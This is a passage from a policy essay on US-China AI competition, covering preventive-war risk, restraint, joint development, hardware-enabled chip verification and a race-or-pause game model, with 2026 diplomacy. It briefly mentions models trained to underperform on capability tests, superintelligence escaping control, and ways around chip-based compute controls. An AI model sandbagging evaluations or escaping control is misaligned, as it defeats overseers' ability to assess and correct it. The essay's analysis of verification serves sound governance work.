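But this reassurance weakens as the breakthrough approaches. If impressive results raise the rival's estimate of the chance of a decisive American advantage from 30 to 60 per cent, the chance of abuse it will tolerate falls from 67 to 33 per cent. The leader would have to make its promises much more convincing just as it stood to gain more from breaking them. It might also not discover that the rival doubted its promises until the rival attacked. Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy partly because it could show, while there was still time to strengthen the promises,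 whether the rival believed them.

Measures that take years to establish would therefore have to start while a decisive lead still seemed unlikely, when few politicians would see a reason to fund them.

### Restraint without a decisive lead

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one state complete dominance. On that assumption, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he also recommends better intelligence, continued investment and a large effort to make society more resilient.

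His plan requires less trust than a promise from a dominant power would, because each side could still defend itself. The plan relies heavily on his forecast of gradual progress. He reports that Chinese experts mostly share that forecast for now, but he accepts that a single obvious threshold could change their minds.

Parts of the plan would also make it harder to carry out the checks that Patell and Guest describe. Mazarr would protect the American AI industry partly by hiding and dispersing it. A rival trying to confirm that the United States had no secret AI system would find this alarming. Washington might have to choose between letting China count its data centres and making them hard to destroy.

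Frelinger and Mueller would stop trying to win the race and give priority to avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes. They want the United States to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Such countermeasures could help whether the United States was ahead or behind. A rival could probably tolerate them if they only protected American forces, but countermeasures that could also disable its nuclear weapons would revive the fear of a decisive lead.

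Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in an older sense in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in January 2026. They want the United States to take on fewer military commitments, avoid unnecessary wars and concentrate on its economy. They think it should still try to lead in AI, but that a Chinese advance would matter only if it was large enough to threaten American security at home. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, partly because the United States has nuclear weapons.

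A rival might find this kind of restraint easier to believe than a promise, because restraint would serve American interests. Years of fewer interventions would also be better evidence than a speech. But the strategy depends on war being expensive and dangerous for Americans, and AI could change that. Lonergan and Jensen themselves hope to replace many soldiers with drones, and Kroenig notes that autonomous weapons may make it easier for leaders to go to war because they don't have to risk their own troops.

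## Whether shared development, verified limits or defensive systems could restore stability

A leading state that promises restraint still keeps its lead, and its rival must decide whether to trust it. Other proposals would instead remove a cause of the danger. If rivals developed a technology together, neither would have to fear falling behind. Rivals that could verify limits on a technology would have less reason to fear a surprise. Strong enough defences would make an attack pointless, whichever side was ahead.

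### Developing the technology together

Drexler thought the democracies and the Soviet bloc might find it easier to develop a technology together than to negotiate limits on it. In arms control, each side tries to hinder the other, and the talks depend on words that both have an incentive to twist. Partners in a joint project want the same result, and their engineers can communicate in mathematics and diagrams. He pointed out that the superpowers had flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s and made tentative plans for a joint space station before relations worsened.

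The space mission is a weak precedent, because neither country's survival depended on what it taught the other. Drexler argued more convincingly that rivals able to accept the constant laboratory inspections that arms control would require could probably also cooperate.

Shared development would end the lag between states but not the advantage of firing first, as his example of the two gunmen shows. In the earlier silo example, better warheads cut the number of surviving missiles from about 40 to almost certainly none. If two states developed those warheads together, each could destroy the missiles in the other's silos. Developing quieter submarines together would instead make both states safer.

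In a joint project, what the partners share matters at least as much as whether they share it equally. AI makes it hard to choose what to share, because a system that helps one navy hide its submarines may also help another find them. A joint project would also not address the risks from third countries, hobbyists or accidents.

Drexler suggested a way to share the benefits of assemblers without giving others a weapon. "Limited assemblers" would make only what their designers had programmed, such as houses or computers. Researchers would work with a "sealed assembler lab" about the size of a thumb. They could build anything inside it, but only information could leave, and sensors would set off a charge to destroy the contents if anybody tried to break in. He hoped that wide access to these devices would weaken other countries' motive to steal assemblers or develop their own. But he expected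 this only to delay them, since people who wanted power would keep trying and eventually succeed.

### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Drexler considered a worldwide ban almost impossible to negotiate or enforce, because research has no natural stopping point and inspectors could not find microscopic replicators or software. Each small advance would also bring medical, military and economic benefits that governments would not want to give up. He doubted that anyone could rule out a breakthrough by a hacker in a basement.

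Today's leading AI systems are relatively easy to find. Aarne and Petrie (2025) report in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of AI chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centres. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a very powerful model on a large number of home computers.

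Governments can also base limits on hardware when the research itself has no natural dividing line. American export controls define which chips matter for AI. Aarne and Petrie report that after the United States revised the controls in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around them. The revised definition evidently covered the right chips, but the smuggling suggests that enforcement was weak.

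Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a hidden project needs. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same algorithms help whoever has the most chips, so a small secret project should stay behind the leading ones. This is true only while the leading projects keep advancing. If a treaty freezes AI at a fixed level, small hidden projects will eventually be able to pass that level, just as they could pass a fixed red line for sabotage. At recent rates of algorithmic progress, a project with one-hundredth of the computing power needed to reach the frozen level would get there in about two to four years. The freeze might slow algorithmic progress by preventing large experiments, but it probably would not stop it.

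Drexler's objection is therefore weaker for present AI than for assemblers, and it becomes stronger the longer a fixed limit lasts.

### A chip that can report on its own use

An inspector who counts chips still doesn't know what they are computing, and a government that let foreigners look might give away its secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the inspector into the hardware. When they wrote, some commercial chips already had simpler security features of this kind, but nobody had built the whole system. It would work as follows:

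1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure, together with a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor.
2. The guarantee processor checks what the chip is doing and signs its reports with a secret key. Outsiders can then confirm that a report came from a genuine device.
3. The guarantee processors in a data centre combine their reports. Thousands of chips can together support one statement, such as that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount.
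4. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the key. They could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.
5. If governments want enforcement as well as reports, the guarantee processor can refuse forbidden tasks, such as training runs above a certain size. It might also block the chip unless it receives an approved update every three months or so.

Like Drexler's sealed laboratory, the enclosure lets information out and, if someone breaks in, destroys what it protects. The owner of the chips could set the rules alone, or every rule change could require approval from several states.

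Rivals would have to trust the device. The designers would publish the plans, but an expert might still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device could lock whenever the processors disagreed. Both processors would sit inside nested enclosures, and each bloc would make some of them.

A manufacturer might also slip altered devices into production. Inspectors could take apart a random sample, perhaps one in every thousand. If the manufacturer has altered *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

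| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sampling alone would probably expose a state that altered enough chips to train a leading model in secret. It would offer almost no protection against a thief, because smuggling a powerful model out of the system might require only one altered device, according to Aarne and Petrie.

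### What the chips could and could not prove

The guarantee processors could show roughly where chips were and how much computing went into a model. They could also show that no model above a certain size had ever been trained on a given set of chips. This second assurance is the most relevant to the fear of a sudden breakthrough, because a government could receive it every month and know that its rival had not begun a forbidden run on those chips.

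This method would provide no information about chips outside the system, so states would also have to register existing chips, monitor chip factories and search for hidden data centres. Aarne and Petrie accept that proving no government had a secret data centre would be quite difficult, but they think states could reduce unregistered computing power to a small amount.

The chips also could not show the purpose of a calculation, such as whether a search for software flaws is meant for defence or attack. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of its abilities, which Petrie and colleagues regard as a very difficult open problem. They also doubt that anyone could list every dangerous ability in advance. If a guarantee processor controlled a military drone, the drone's owner might swap the processor for an unrestricted one when war began.

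The chips might do more to reduce a lead than to conceal it. A leading state could give a rival permanent, private use of its best model on protected chips, without letting the rival copy the model or remove its safeguards. The leader would still choose which models to share, and a rival with few chips would gain less. Alternatively, the chips could require several states to approve any large training run.

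Enforced rules could also ease the commitment problem, because even a powerful state would find it hard to abandon them quickly. A state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones, but Petrie and colleagues expect this to happen gradually. In the models of preventive war, a slow loss of power was much less likely to cause an attack than a sudden one. The rules would therefore be useful even if they only made leaving take two years, provided other states noticed.

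Petrie and colleagues estimate that such an agreement could be stable if a state that cheated had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, an uncoordinated race had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and dominance was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If the agreement is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping the agreement. A government that valued dominance at 3 would keep the agreement only if its chance of winning by cheating were below about 37 per cent, so inspectors would have to detect cheating much earlier.

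The designers expect a highly secure version to take several years to develop. Locks, seals, cameras, ordinary inspections and rewards for whistleblowers could be ready sooner, but rivals would have to trust each other more or reveal more of their secrets.

### When a pause would serve each state's interest

Verification helps only if states want a limit. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with a model of two states. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

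Each state either races or pauses. Racing improves its chance of winning, but a superintelligence built by racing has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. Pausing removes this risk from the state's own project. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A loss of control lowers each state's payoff by *C*.

Let *r* be the risk from racing, σ the amount of luck in the race, and *Q* the rival's chance of winning if both states behave alike. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

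*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) × *Q* − 1.

If the rival races, the state does better to pause when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*) × (e^(*r*/σ) − 1) × *Q* − 1.

Pausing alone usually requires a much greater fear of catastrophe, because it gives the rival a better chance of winning. The two conditions produce four "strategic worlds":

- In **Preemption**, both states race. This is close to the "suicide region" described earlier, because they may race even if they expect ruin.
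- In **Trust**, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it.
- In **Safe Harmony**, both pause.

The table applies the formulas to two equally capable states. *C* is measured relative to a safe win, so a *C* of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

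| Assumptions | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| More luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A pause can make sense even for a government that doesn't consider catastrophe infinitely bad. In the top row, two equal rivals that both put *C* at 3 would pause if each trusted the other to pause too. Anything that makes winning less valuable, such as a promise to share the benefits, widens the range in which they could agree to pause.

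An unequal race gives different results. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike, with the other assumptions as in the top row. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Values in between produce Subversion, where the leader would pause but the laggard would take the risk of racing. At a *C* of 3, trust would be enough for equal rivals to pause, but this laggard would still race.

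The 15 per cent risk is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5 per cent, equal rivals in the top row would need a *C* of at least 2.9, instead of 1.6, before they could agree to pause. The model also leaves out verification by assuming that a state which chooses to pause does so.

A more serious difficulty is that one state always wins in the model, even if both pause. The pause makes superintelligence safe but does not prevent it, so the winner still gains its advantage. In the unequal example, the laggard would accept a safe race that it had an 88 per cent chance of losing, but the model includes no option to attack the leader instead. Even Safe Harmony could therefore leave a state with the fear Drexler described, unless the pause also reduced the winner's advantage.

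Roussel and colleagues see little room for a moratorium at present, but they think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of official AI safety institutes. These are indirect signs of how a government would weigh *C* against *W*. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

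### Defences that could not attack

Drexler's lasting answer was an active shield, an automated system that protects without threatening anyone. His example of a shield against existing weapons was a space-based network that would detect a mass missile launch, assess whether it looked like a first strike and try to destroy the missiles. It would fire only at very large launches, so nobody could use it to attack or to keep a rival out of space. It could treat both sides alike, and no general would control it from day to day. He compared it to a sea or a mountain range that protects the countries on either side.

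A shield like this might protect a country's ability to retaliate as well as its territory. Suppose it ignores launches of fewer than 50 missiles. An attacker trying to destroy 1,000 silos would have to launch far more than that, so the shield would engage. If only 40 of the victim's missiles survived, they could still get through in reply. The shield would weaken a disarming strike without blocking retaliation, which is what crisis stability requires. But an attacker might evade it by launching 49 missiles at a time, though this would give the victim some warning, or by using weapons that never pass through space. The threshold would also leave cities exposed, since 49 missiles could destroy a great many of them.

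A missile shield could restore stability only if rivals believed in its limits. Drexler noted that almost any system able to destroy missiles could also destroy an opponent's defences, or stop the opponent from building them. He proposed letting other countries inspect the important designs, parts and stages of production, since they could learn what the system would do without learning how to make it. Inspectors would also need to know that nobody could change the limits later. Replacing a satellite's hardware in orbit would be difficult, but its owner could send new software unless the hardware blocked it.

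The shield against hostile replicators would consist of nanomachines that hunted them as white blood cells hunt germs. Drexler thought the defender would have the usual advantages of home ground and stockpiles, and could also practise in advance. Engineers, hobbyists and AI systems would invent attacks and defences inside sealed laboratories and test them against each other until they found a defence that reliably won. He reasoned that the AI engineers he imagined could provide a million years of engineering progress in one year. This advantage would be much smaller against an attacker with similar AI, and the estimate depends on the work not having to wait for physical tests.

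One side would probably need a lead before it could build the shield. Only assemblers could build the shield's nanomachines, so dangerous replicators would become possible before any defence against them. Drexler therefore wanted the democracies to stay far enough ahead to proceed carefully, because he thought they might panic if they feared losing the race. He also expected the shield to work partly because the leader would stop its opponents from catching up. The shield would then have to stop only what someone could assemble secretly inside the protected territory, instead of an attack backed by the resources of "half a continent".

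The shield therefore does little to reassure a rival in the years when the rival is most afraid. Until the defence was finished, the rival would have to live under a power already strong enough to suppress competitors. Building the shield jointly, which Drexler also considered, might reduce that fear. The partners would exchange only the technology they needed to cooperate and verify the result. Sharing a defence avoids much of the trouble with sharing weapons, but the partners would still have to agree before either had a decisive lead.

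### A single security system

Gubrud doubted that armed rivals could be safe from one another once they had assemblers. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that separate armies within reach of each other could come into confrontation even without hostility between them.

Gubrud expected weak monitoring agreements to collapse in a crisis, so he proposed merging states' security arrangements. Countries would give up some of their sovereignty to allow intrusive inspections, continue nuclear disarmament and enter cooperative military arrangements. They would also settle who owned the resources of the oceans and space before new technology made these worth fighting over. The result would be "in effect a single global regime", though each country would keep its own local laws and customs. Gubrud wanted this regime to develop by mutual agreement because he recognised that a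 world government could become a global tyranny.

A system strong enough to stop any state from arming might also be strong enough to rule every state. Whoever captured it would have the decisive advantage it was supposed to prevent. Drexler warned that only policing "on a totalitarian scale" could suppress independent development indefinitely, and judged such policing roughly as dangerous as the problem it was meant to solve. He wanted checks and balances and open scrutiny of any institution that held such power.

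Petrie and colleagues face the same objection, because whoever controlled the rules on AI chips could control much of the world's AI. They suggest that several major states should have to approve every rule, or that the chips should only report violations and leave enforcement to governments.

Requiring more approvals makes abuse less likely but also delays action. Suppose five states vote independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of supporting an urgently needed rule and a 30 per cent chance of supporting an abusive one. If all five must agree, the abusive rule almost never passes, but the needed one fails about 41 per cent of the time. If three votes are enough, the needed rule passes 99 per cent of the time and the abusive one 16 per cent. A fast breakthrough would strengthen the case for the lower requirement, because the states might not have time for a second vote.

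### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy has so far produced much less than any of these arrangements. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks concern a moratorium on superintelligence.

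The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. If an American AI system escaped control and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could use the incident channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack might also deny it.

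Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. It would be harder to hold either army to a rule based on the Chinese version. Even Bessent's version would be hard to verify, because outsiders could not easily tell a commander who makes a decision from one who approves whatever the machine recommends. Bessent's version would also leave a state free to use AI to find submarines or design weapons.

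The United States and China are still competing for computing power. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such rules work against shared development because they are meant to preserve a lead.

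China's foreign ministry said after the Shenzhen meeting that China and the United States would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but gave no details or timetable. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that analysts saw few concrete American gains from the year's three summits. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

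The planned exchange on testing could be a first step towards verification. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a small number of trusted chips could run agreed tests on finished models without either country revealing how its models work. The tests would cover only the models each government chose to submit, but they would let the two countries practise checking each other's claims before much depended on the results.
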